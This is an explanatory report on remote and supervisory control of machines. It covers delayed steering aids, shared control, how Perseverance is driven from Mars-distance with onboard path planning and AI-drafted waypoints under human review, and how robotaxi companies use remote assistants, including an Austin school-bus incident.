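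The marker improved steering in all 16 combinations of speed and terrain. It reduced the typical deviation from the road by 11% to 42%, calculated from the variance ratios that Leslie and colleagues report. The deviation was still 2 to 10 times as large as without delay, and on flat ground it was 4 to 7 times as large. Even the flat-ground results from the simulator do not support the earlier conclusion that drivers using the device could do nearly as well as drivers with no delay. Braisted, who had developed the device, based that conclusion on tests on a football field.

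Most of the students thought the marker gave them little or no help. Leslie and colleagues suggest that the students became frustrated because they could not keep it on the road, even when they were steering well for a delayed link. The marker also did not account for the vehicle's roll and pitch, so it was sometimes misleading on rough terrain. The researchers did not control how much each student used it, so the measured benefit may be lower than a driver could get by relying on it fully.

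### Shared control

In shared control, the machine corrects or completes the person's input. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remotely operated ground robots, places shared control on a continuum between direct control and supervised autonomy. In the "safeguarded" mode, which is next to direct control, the operator drives but the robot can limit dangerous movements, much as the Lunokhods stopped when they tilted.

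A simple form of shared control is a weighted average of two commands:

final command = α × person's command + (1 − α) × machine's command

The person has full control when α = 1, and the machine does when α = 0. The weight can change during a task. In drilling, for example, the person may bring the drill close to a mark on the wall, and the robot may then set it at a right angle to the surface. This division of work helps when the link is delayed because the robot makes the fine corrections from its own sensors, so the person's coarse movement can be slow and slightly inaccurate. The robot's control loop has a very short delay, so it can use a high *K* and remain stable.

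The operator and the robot may also disagree. An operator watching video may reject a slope that the robot has measured and found safe, or ignore a warning because of past experience. A weighted average of their commands is a poor way to settle this, because if one steers left around a rock and the other steers right, the average goes into the rock. Designers therefore add rules about whose command takes priority. These rules are hard to apply well over a long delay, because the operator may overrule a decision that made sense in a situation the operator has not yet seen.

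### Short commands

The operator gives up more control by sending a short command, such as "grasp" or "drive two metres", which the machine carries out alone. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed this method, called supervisory control, for work on the Moon and beyond.

If one command replaces four separate movements, the operator waits once instead of four times. With a delay of 2.1 seconds, Ferrell's formula then gives 7.3 seconds instead of 14.2 for the 5-second task above, assuming the machine works as fast as the person. On Mars, ten moves with a wait after each would take more than four hours, almost all of it waiting.

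The machine can do this only if it has the positions of the objects it works on. In *Superman*, a 1979 report on their computer-aided arm, Brooks and Sheridan call a task "absolute" if its position relative to the arm is known beforehand and "relative" if it is not. A tool rack bolted to the vehicle is an absolute target, so the computer can fetch a tool unaided. A nut on a structure the vehicle has just reached is a relative target, so the operator first has to show the arm where it is. If the vehicle drifts while the arm works, the computer also has to keep updating the nut's position.

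Short commands can also help when there is no delay. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, built a system with three increasingly automatic levels of control and found an advantage for programmed movements both with direct control and with a 3-second delay. Brooks and Sheridan give link failure as another reason to put some control on board. An undersea vehicle that loses contact should be able to continue its task, stop or return to the surface.

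### Remote, shared and automatic control of the same job

Remote work can be slow even over a fast link. Brooks and Sheridan reported in 1979 that divers worked on average about four times as fast as mechanical arms, whether the arms' operator was in a submersible or on the surface. A recent experiment with a building robot also separates the difficulty of remote control from the effect of delay.

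In *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a two-armed robot drill a hole, place a bracket and fasten a screw on a concrete plate in a laboratory. In remote control, a person moved both arms with a virtual reality headset and hand controllers. In shared control, the person chose the target and made the coarse movements, while the robot did the fine alignment and steps such as drilling. In automatic control, the robot followed a fixed sequence by itself. The delay between the hand controllers and the robot was only 45 milliseconds, which allows a *K* of about 35 per second, so the experiment compares kinds of control but provides little evidence about the effect of delay.

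Ten people without experience of this kind of remote control did 100 trials of each job in each of the first two modes. The robot did 100 automatic runs of each job. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the average time of the successful ones.

| Job | Remote | Shared | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling a hole | 53%, 93 seconds | 82%, 39 seconds | 96%, 15 seconds |
| Placing a bracket | 4%, 199 seconds | 81%, 74 seconds | 97%, 41 seconds |
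| Fastening a screw | 3%, 231 seconds | 68%, 110 seconds | 93%, 58 seconds |

Automatic control did best on every job, but it had the benefit of marked targets, calibrated cameras, good light and preprogrammed movements. The test was also hard on remote control, because the operators were novices with 35 minutes of instruction and three practice trials per job, and two of the jobs required them to swing an arm round to the far side of the plate. The very low scores for brackets and screws may reflect that manoeuvre more than remote control in general, and the average times for those jobs are based on only four and three successes.

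The researchers also varied which drilling steps the person did. When the person only chose the target and brought the drill near it, 88% of attempts succeeded and the holes were on average 3 degrees off perpendicular. Having the person also do the fine alignment caused most of the loss of accuracy, lowering the success rate to 72% and raising the error to 12 degrees.

Chen and colleagues then made the drilling harder for the cameras, with 100 more attempts in each mode under each condition.

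| Condition | Shared | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 96% |
| Objects falling through the scene | 82% | 93% |
| A quarter of the view blocked | 81% | 91% |
| Dim light | 80% | 75% |
| Changing coloured light | 76% | 63% |
| Half of the view blocked | 77% | 56% |
| The robot's own arm in the way | 75% | 47% |
| Other moving objects | 74% | 42% |
| Three quarters of the view blocked | 73% | 33% |

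The automatic sequence coped with brief or mild disturbances, but it could not make a new plan when a disturbance lasted. The operators could look again, correct the target and have the robot retry the step. Their success rate never fell below 73%, though even in normal conditions they failed in almost one attempt in five.

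## How Mars rovers are driven from Earth

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, which makes driving a rover there with a joystick impossible, as *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains. The paper comes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which built and operates the American rovers. Mars rovers are often called remotely piloted vehicles, and JPL calls some of its engineers rover drivers, although none of them steers.

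In Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, from October 2026, Mark Maimone gave nearly the opposite description. Maimone, deputy chief of the team that operates Perseverance, said the rover had just set a distance record "by making its own decisions about the path". Each description fits some parts of a drive better than others, and JPL's engineers have published enough detail to tell which.

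Perseverance, a car-sized rover with six wheels, landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021 to collect rock samples. By 11 October 2026 it had driven 45.22 kilometres, according to *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026). The previous record holder, Opportunity, took almost 15 years to drive 45.16 kilometres.

### One day's drive

The team plans in sols, or Martian days, which are about 40 minutes longer than Earth days. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto et al., 2023) describes the routine during a month in spring 2022, when the rover drove 5 kilometres to an ancient river delta.

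A planning shift starts with the rover's data from the last drive, which includes pictures of the ground around it, a record of its motion and reports of any faults. An analyst checks whether a fault ended the drive early, whether all the wheels are on the ground and whether there are hazards nearby, and then declares driving "go" or "no-go". The campaign had only one "no-go", after a software bug reset the rover's computer in the middle of a drive.

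Each day's goal usually lies on a route that planners and scientists drew well in advance from orbital images. For the 2022 campaign, they could send the rover 2.4 kilometres through a field of sand ripples or 4.8 kilometres around it. They expected the rover to drive itself 200 to 250 metres per sol on the long route, but less than 50 metres on many sols among the ripples. The long route would take about 21 sols of driving at 225 metres per sol, while the short one would take 48 at 50 metres per sol. They chose the long route, and the rover finished it in 24 drives.

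Engineers called rover planners then draw the day's drive in detail. They choose the exact path for up to the first 30 metres, using a three-dimensional model of the ground they make from the rover's latest pictures. Beyond that, they set waypoints, typically about 120 metres apart, and let the rover choose the path between them. They also mark "keep-in" zones, which the rover must not leave, and "keep-out" zones, which it must not enter. A keep-out zone might contain a sand trap, a scientific target or a sample tube on the ground. A drawing program turns the sketch into commands, and other software checks them and estimates how long the drive will take.

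The team sends the plan through NASA's network of large radio antennas. The rover warms its motors and starts driving late in the morning. It continues until its driving time runs out, the Sun gets low enough to shine into its cameras, or it has to stop for radio contact. The planners never had more than four and a quarter hours of driving time in a sol. After stopping, the rover sends new pictures to Earth for the next planning shift.

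The rover averages 93 metres per hour when it drives itself, so it covers about 39 metres in the 25 minutes a signal typically takes to travel to Earth and back. By the time a picture of a rock 15 metres ahead reached Earth, the rover would have passed the rock. In December 2025, when Mars was 362 million kilometres away, the round trip took 40 minutes, long enough for the rover to drive 62 metres.

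Planners wait much longer than 25 minutes to see the effect of a command, because they normally send one plan and see its results after the drive. A Friday plan usually covers three sols. In April 2022, planners extended a drive on two successive sols without knowing where the rover was. The rover stored the number of the last section it had reached, resumed from there, and covered 699.9 metres over three sols.

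### The drive modes

Perseverance has four drive modes, which differ in who chooses the path and what happens when there is an obstacle. The table gives the distance driven in each mode up to 11 December 2025, as reported in *Roving on the Edge* by Maimone, Verma and colleagues.

| Mode | Who chooses the path | What the rover does about an obstacle ahead | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
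| Unguarded | People | Follows the path regardless | 9.9 km | 23.42% |
| Guarded | People | Stops before reaching it | 0.3 km | 0.61% |
| Avoid keep-out zones | The rover, but only to get around zones that people marked | Does not look for obstacles in the terrain | 0 km | 0% |
| Avoid-all | The rover, between waypoints | Drives around it | 31.9 km | 75.28% |

In unguarded mode, the rover still measures its own motion, usually by visual odometry, which compares successive pictures to work out how far it has moved. Counting wheel turns alone is unreliable because wheels slip in sand. If the wheels turn far enough to travel 1 metre but the pictures show that the rover moved only 40 centimetres, the slip is 60%. The rover used visual odometry for over 99% of its driving. It also checks its tilt eight times a second and stops if the angle exceeds a limit.

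On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, the longest drive by any rover in one sol. The rover chose its own path for 403 metres, in avoid-all mode, and people chose the path for the remaining distance of less than 9 metres. At its average self-driving speed, the trip would take about 4.4 hours, long enough for a radio signal to make ten round trips between Earth and Mars. The team contributed mainly by making the driving day longer. They started the drive as soon as the motors were warm and accounted for the slope of the ground when calculating when the Sun would enter the cameras' view.

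### Two ways to count autonomous driving

Maimone and colleagues report that the rover drove over 90% of its 42.3 kilometres autonomously, but they do not explain why the avoid-all and guarded modes together account for only 76%.

An earlier paper by much of the same team does explain it. Verma, Maimone and colleagues, in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, count three kinds of driving as autonomous: avoid-all, guarded, and unguarded driving with terrain mapping switched on. Their figures for September 2024 are:

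| Kind of driving | Share of distance |
|---|---|
| Avoid-all | 75.08% |
| Guarded | 0.61% |
| Unguarded, with terrain mapping | 15.31% |
| Total that counts as autonomous | 91.00% |

In the third kind, the rover builds a map of the terrain but does not use it, and follows the path sent from Earth. Maimone and colleagues do not give this kind's share separately for December 2025, but it must be at least 14 of the 23 percentage points of unguarded driving for the total to exceed 90%.

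The 90% figure therefore measures how much of the time the rover processed terrain information or could act on it. The 75% better shows who chose the path. By that measure, Maimone's remark about the rover making its own decisions is right for three quarters of the distance.

Both shares also depend on the kind of trip. Since people plan at most the first few tens of metres of a long drive, the rover's share rises with distance. It reached 94.8% in the 2022 campaign, when the team had paused most of the science. On a short drive to a rock that scientists want to examine, people may plan every movement.

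### How the rover picks a path

In avoid-all mode, a program called Enhanced Autonomous Navigation, or ENav, chooses the path. It checks for hazards up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). The rover takes a pair of pictures about every metre and calculates the height of the ground from the differences between them.

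ENav then compares possible paths. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes the process with the settings of one set of experiments:

1. ENav considers 14 ways to begin, including 13 turns on the spot and no turn at all. Each continues with one of 11 arcs 3 metres long and then another of 11 such arcs. This gives 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, each reaching about 6 metres ahead.
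2. It gives every path a cost, which is higher if the path needs more time for steering, and sorts the paths from cheapest to most expensive.
3. Starting with the cheapest, it checks at regular intervals whether the rover would have enough clearance. A path that breaks a safety limit gets an infinite cost.
4. After finding a safe path, it checks more candidates until it reaches a set number, and then takes the cheapest safe path it has found.

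The clearance check takes up most of the computing time, so ENav sorts the paths before checking them. However, *MLNav* (2022) points out that if the best path is far down the list, ENav can stop before reaching it and take a worse one.

The wheels may slip and not end up where planned, so ENav draws a box around all the places where each wheel could be after about a metre of driving, and checks the whole box. On slopes where it predicts more slip, the boxes are larger and more paths fail the check.

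When every path fails, the rover stops and reports the failure. The team regards most of these stops as normal, since the rover has avoided an obstacle that nobody knew about. In 2023, ENav guided Perseverance through a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak in six sols of driving. Clarksville Online's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Maximizes Scientific Research on Mars with Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the straight-line route as 520 metres and the actual drive as 759 metres. Much of the extra distance came from detours around rocks that did not show up in orbital images.

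ENav assesses only the shape of the ground, so it can classify a smooth patch of loose sand as safe even though the wheels may slip badly there. In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise such ground from Perseverance's records, which covered 45 kilometres and included 43,000 pictures. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.874 at telling good ground from bad, compared with 0.816 for the best existing method. They have combined it with ENav on a test rover on Earth. That rover needed a separate computer to run the model, so the experiment does not show that Perseverance could run it on Mars.

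### Why earlier rovers drove themselves less

Every NASA rover has had some ability to drive itself, but self-driving was very slow before Perseverance. Sojourner, which landed in 1997, had to stop every 13 centimetres to study the ground. The table compares the later rovers, using technical data from Rankin and colleagues and distance shares from Universe Today and from Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

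| Rover | Landed | Pause to study the ground while self-driving | Share of distance self-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit and Opportunity | 2004 | About 2 minutes per step | About 5% |
| Curiosity | 2012 | About 2 minutes per step | About 6.2% |
| Perseverance | 2021 | Usually none, except when steering | About 75%, or 90% by the broader count |

When self-driving, Spirit and Opportunity could go at most half a metre between two-minute pauses, so they could cover no more than 15 metres in an hour. Planners therefore used self-driving mainly to add some distance at the end of a path they had chosen themselves.

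Perseverance has a second computer for processing pictures, so it can plan its next movement while still making the current one. It averages 93 metres per hour in avoid-all mode, compared with 82 in unguarded mode, so planners no longer lose time by letting the rover choose its own route.

Curiosity's 6.2% reflects wheel damage and its science team's priorities, which limited the use of self-driving, as well as what its software can do. Perseverance's 90% may not be directly comparable, because it includes unguarded driving with mapping. The contrast is clearer in the distances driven. In one month of 2022, Perseverance drove itself 4.3 times as far as Curiosity had since landing in 2012.

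A rover can drive itself for a large share of its total distance but only a short way in any one sol. During a period that Rankin and colleagues describe, China's Zhurong rover, which landed in 2021, drove itself for more than 40% of its distance, but at most 15 metres in one sol.

### What people still had to decide

Visual odometry software needs features such as pebbles to follow from one picture to the next. In late 2024, Perseverance's software often found too few on a 75-metre stretch near the top of the crater rim. It failed 34 times over three drives between 25 November and 3 December, which was 42% of all its failures in the mission up to December 2025.

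The rover has a standard protection that ends a drive when visual odometry keeps failing, because a rover that cannot measure its slip might be digging itself into sand. The protection stopped the first two drives. Before the third, the planners switched it off and wrote their own "slip check", which required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres.

They chose 20 metres because, according to the mechanical specifications, the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels for that distance without moving forward, and because the ground had been firm on the previous drives. Visual odometry kept failing for the first 26 metres of the third drive, but the rover continued until it reached ground with more features, where visual odometry worked normally again.

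The rover correctly detected the failures both times it stopped, but it couldn't judge whether stopping was still worthwhile. That judgment required knowledge of the wheels' design, the condition of the soil and the consequences of losing more sols. The planners changed one of the rules by which the rover controlled itself and waited for the result, rather than steering it out of trouble themselves.

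People also set the limits that ENav uses. It originally rejected any slope steeper than 16 degrees, which was rarely a problem on the crater floor. In March 2024, the rover entered an area with denser rocks and steeper slopes, where ENav could not find a path, so rover planners chose the paths themselves for two months. Their drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for the mission's self-driven ones, because the planners could plan only as far as they could see clearly.

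During those months, a group of planners and software developers reviewed the settings, raised the slope limit to 20 degrees and reduced the required clearance under the rover from 25 to 20 centimetres. In August, after thousands of simulated drives, they raised the slope limit to 24 degrees. The rover then stopped reporting that it had found no path, although some drives still ended early because of slip. Much of the improvement thus came from people deciding that the rover could safely take more risk.

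Human judgement of the ground can be wrong too. In autumn 2024 the team expected an easy climb up a hill called Summerland Trail, which looked like ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed. The soil turned out to be much looser, and many drives ended early. The planners noticed rocks showing through the soil on the northern side, sent the rover there, and had it drive across the slope and backwards to reduce slip. At another site, Midtoya, the wheels slipped by more than 94%, and the scientists gave up on the bedrock they had wanted to study.

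### Waypoints from an AI model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints drawn by Claude, an AI model from the company Anthropic. Human planners had done this task since the first rover. JPL used Claude on Earth, before each drive.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned a rover's route. JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from their years of driving rovers. Claude analysed orbital images, built a path from 10-metre segments, and reviewed and revised its waypoints. It then wrote the commands in a programming language that JPL had developed for earlier rovers.

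Before sending the plan, the engineers ran its commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables to predict the rover's positions and any hazards. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital pictures did. Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures, so the drivers split the route there into shorter segments. The rover then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

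JPL's announcement describes the route as safe and made without input from human route planners. According to Anthropic, that is true only of the draft. The correction also concerned sand, which ENav is poor at judging. If Claude had put a waypoint behind a boulder, the rover could probably have driven around it, but the rover might have driven straight into soft ground to reach a badly placed waypoint.

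The engineers estimate that the method will halve route-planning time, according to Anthropic, which sells the model. Two successful drives are too few to show how often such plans would fail. In October 2026, Verma wrote that the team was still exploring the use of generative AI to propose ways of guiding the rover along its route.

### Finding its own position

The other new ability changed what the rover does on Mars. Each visual odometry measurement has a small error, and the errors add up. After a long drive, the rover's estimate of its position could be wrong by up to 35 metres, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026).

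To keep the rover safe, the software enlarges the keep-out zones and shrinks the keep-in zones as the rover's position becomes less certain. If two keep-out zones are 20 metres apart and the position is uncertain by 10 metres, the gap between them closes on the map. This happened in March 2022 between the rims of two craters. After driving 470 metres over three sols, the rover stopped because it could not find a path certain to avoid both zones.

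Until 2026, only people could solve this problem. The rover sent a panorama to Earth, where specialists compared it with pictures from orbit and worked out where the rover was. The team then sent the position back with the next plan. The whole process could take a day or more.

On 2 February 2026, Perseverance found its position on an orbital map by itself for the first time in regular operations. After driving 159 metres, it took five pairs of pictures, converted them into a view from above and matched that view to the map in its memory. The method takes about two minutes and is accurate to within about 25 centimetres. In earlier tests with data from 264 of the rover's stops, it had found the right position every time.

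The calculation runs on a phone processor that the rover previously used to communicate with its helicopter, Ingenuity. The chip has no special protection against radiation, and some of its memory has become unreliable. The rover therefore runs the calculation at least twice and accepts the answer only if the results agree to within about 10 centimetres. On 2 February the first attempt failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave the same position. The method worked again on 16 February.

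The rover needs an orbital map of the area, which limits how far it can now drive without instructions, although JPL describes that distance as potentially unlimited. The map for the February drives, which the team had uploaded two months earlier, covered only about one square kilometre. People also still choose the destination and mark the zones.

### Who makes each decision

The table sorts the decisions in a drive by the kind of control they involve.

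| Decision | Who makes it | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Where to go, and when to give up on a target | People | Supervision |
| Every turn of an unguarded stretch | People, before the drive | Closest to remote control |
| Waypoints | People; Claude for two drives, with human review | Supervision |
| Keep-in and keep-out zones | People | Supervision |
| Limits on slope, slip and clearance, and which protections are on | People | Supervision |
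| The path between waypoints in avoid-all mode | The rover | The rover's own |
| Whether to stop during a drive | The rover, by rules that people set | The rover's own |
| Where the rover is after a long drive | People until February 2026; now also the rover | The rover's own when it uses the orbital map |

No part of these drives is strictly remote control. Unguarded driving comes closest because people choose the whole path, but they cannot use the result of one turn to correct the next. Most of their work is supervision, and it includes all five of Sheridan's tasks, from planning the route to learning from a failed drive. The rover chooses its path for about three quarters of the distance, within limits that people set.

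## Vehicles that ask people for help

A Mars rover that cannot find a safe path stops and waits for its next plan, which may take a day to arrive. A robotaxi that cannot work out how to pass a double-parked van blocks traffic, perhaps with a passenger inside, and needs help within seconds. Robotaxi companies keep workers on duty to help. At Waymo, the largest American operator, these workers answer questions from the cars rather than watching them. The car's software determines when it needs a person, sends a question and keeps driving. One worker can therefore help many vehicles, if the software detects when it needs help and the vehicles do not all need it at once.

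### Remote driving and remote assistance

J3016, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is the standard that sets the levels of driving automation. It distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. In remote driving, a distant person does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking, accelerating and changing gear. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle in a situation its own system cannot manage, and the vehicle continues to drive itself.

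FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, reproduces the standard's notes on remote driving. A remote driver watches for hazards, responds to them and can override the automation. The standard does not classify remote driving as automation, and it avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently.

SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), applies the distinction to a passing manoeuvre. The vehicle is at level 3 if a person drives it remotely through the manoeuvre and at level 4 if the person sends instructions and the vehicle passes by itself, although a bystander could not tell the difference.

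AVSC, an industry consortium that writes safety guidance for automated vehicles, calls the conditions that lead a vehicle to request assistance "triggers" (AVSC, 2023). The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) reproduces the consortium's examples of what a human assistant may then do: confirm or change a planned manoeuvre or path, identify an unknown object, temporarily relax a driving rule, or close an area to the vehicle. EU rules for fully automated vehicles allow a remote operator to help in such ways but not to drive. French rules also require the operator to have a driving licence for that category of vehicle.

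The British standards body, BSI (2023), also counts monitoring the road as remote driving if the person watching is ready to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention. Under that definition, a person who watches one car's video, ready to press a brake button, is a remote driver even on a day when they never press it.

### One request from trigger to answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote workers operate. Markey's office published the replies together, beginning with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Waymo's letter gives the most detail on how a request is handled from start to finish.

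1. The car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle it might drive around. The software may send a request even if it could confidently proceed without help.
2. A computer system assigns the request to a free agent who has passed a test for that kind of question. Some questions are as simple as whether a passenger has left the car dirty.
3. The request travels to the agent. The median one-way transmission time is about 150 milliseconds to Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines.
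4. While the agent studies the scene, the car keeps driving and keeps working on its own question. Most of the time it finds an answer before the agent does.
5. If the question is still open, the agent answers it or suggests a path.
6. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors show at that moment, and follows it, delays it or refuses it.
7. The agent returns to a common pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

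The exchange takes "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter, so the agent's thinking takes longer than the transmission. In one example, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the route. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space, the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

Asking for help is too slow for emergencies, and Waymo says it did not design the requests to help avoid collisions. In Santa Monica, California, a student walked into the road between queuing cars, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit the student, who reported minor injuries. After the crash, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

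### What the companies allow

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that the vehicle keeps driving while a person advises it, and that it will not follow unsafe advice. The companies differ in what else they let the person do. The table combines information from their letters with transmission times from his office's later report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

| Company | What the remote worker can do | Can the worker drive? | One-way transmission time |
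|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve those the vehicle proposes | No | 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | No | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
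| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | No, but see the 2 mph tool below | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No | 333 ms at worst |

Aurora has designed its trucks so that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate them from outside. If no specialist answers a truck's request for help, the truck should still be able to get to safety, for example by pulling off the motorway. Motional's vehicles cannot hand over control either. If a vehicle cannot resolve a problem with an agent's help, it stays where it is and the company may send someone to it.

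Tesla's operators may drive the car after everything else has failed. They can take control only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits it to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services. This is remote driving under J3016, and signal delay matters again because a car moving at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres during a 0.3-second delay.

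Waymo has a tool that comes close to the same boundary. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. In February 2026 the company said nobody had used the tool outside training.

Markey's office criticised the wide range of transmission times and cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also acknowledged that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The two limits need not be similar, because an adviser is outside the control loop, while a remote driver is part of it and delay makes their steering unstable. A delayed picture can still lead an adviser to make a bad suggestion, which the car then has to detect.

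### How often people intervene

None of the seven companies would say how often its vehicles need help. Markey's office argues that a car that needs frequent help still relies heavily on people, even if nobody steers it. It also argues that the public cannot judge the companies' claims about autonomy without these figures. According to a March 2026 press release from his office, Markey was preparing legislation on remote assistance that would include reporting requirements.

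Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its system performs. It said that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, and that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved. The company also called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress.

The first part of that reply is reasonable, since a car that asks out of caution and then solves the problem alone has not depended on anyone. But Markey also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would exclude every request the car settled by itself, and Waymo withheld it too.

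Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped vehicles get past unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share had fallen to about 6% by 2026. The company attributes the drop to better lane changing and avoidance. The vehicles now need help with different things, but these percentages don't show whether they need it less often.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a remote agent gave a Waymo car a wrong answer, according to preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

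At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so the law required drivers in both directions to stop. A Waymo car with nobody in it, approaching from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

The car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

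The NTSB has not determined why the agent answered "No". Markey's office suggested that the agent may have lacked an American driving licence or seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection. The first is less likely because the agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo agents without American licences are in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second probably doesn't explain the answer either, because the bus was stopped with its stop arms out throughout the exchange.

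The incident was one of a series. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin by late January. Waymo said that none had involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. On 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the agent's mistake, Waymo finished updating the cars' software to address the problem.

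In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to the agency's filing, which Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarises. The query, which is not a finding of fault, will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

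### Whether answering questions amounts to control

The agent in Michigan was not driving under the J3016 definition. The agent did not choose when to get involved, could not steer or brake, and saw the street only because the car had sent a request. Under Merat and colleagues' classification, such a person would be out of the loop until the request arrived. The agent did only part of one of Sheridan's five supervisory tasks, intervening, and only when the car asked.

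But the agent's answer determined what the car did. The car had stopped and was waiting, and the answer "No" led it to move again. For those few seconds, the agent had as much influence over whether the car moved as a driver with a foot on the brake.

The companies' main safeguard is the car's ability to reject bad advice, which works better for some kinds of advice than others. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car can detect the cyclist with its own sensors. The car had no better source for checking the answer about the bus, because it had asked about the very thing its own software had failed to settle. A car could reject such an answer only if it were programmed to rely less on agents in general when a mistake could be serious, for example by requiring a second agent to agree before it passes anything that might be a school bus.

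Specialists disagree about whether an assistant should answer such questions. AVSC's examples of remote assistance include confirming what an object is. *Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* (2021) holds that an assistant cannot supply a classification to the vehicle, because recognising objects is part of the driving task, which the automated system has to perform itself. Under that view, the agent in Michigan performed a small part of the driving task.

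The engineers who write the triggers for help requests have more lasting control than the agents who answer them. They decide which situations lead to a question, what the question is, and what the car does with each possible reply. An agent who waits for requests can correct the car only when it is unsure enough to ask, and so cannot correct mistakes it makes with high confidence.

### How many machines one person can serve

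Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can serve at once. The usual estimate uses neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working again.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 20 seconds of attention (its interaction time). The person can attend to three other robots for 20 seconds each before the first needs attention again, so the fan-out, the number of robots one person can serve, is four. Either doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds or halving the interaction time to 10 seconds raises the fan-out to seven.

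The formula is best treated as an upper limit, because it assumes that machines need attention at regular intervals, one at a time, that every interaction takes the same time, and that the person switches between them instantly and never rests. Real requests arrive in bunches. An agent who turns to a new car also has to understand an unfamiliar street before answering, which adds to the interaction time. A person who is constantly busy will probably not maintain the quality of their work. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) summarises studies in which people performed worse under both very high and very low workloads, so an operator with too few machines may also do badly.

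Waymo said in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. It has not published the average time an agent spends on a request, so the example here assumes 30 seconds, and all results based on that figure are illustrative.

If each request takes 30 seconds, one agent can handle two a minute and 70 agents can handle 140. With 3,000 vehicles, that is enough for each one to request help about every 21 minutes. The table compares this with a fleet in which every car requests help every 5 minutes.

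| | One request per car every 21 minutes | One request per car every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 140 | 600 |
| Agents needed | 70 | 300 |
| Fan-out | 43 | 10 |

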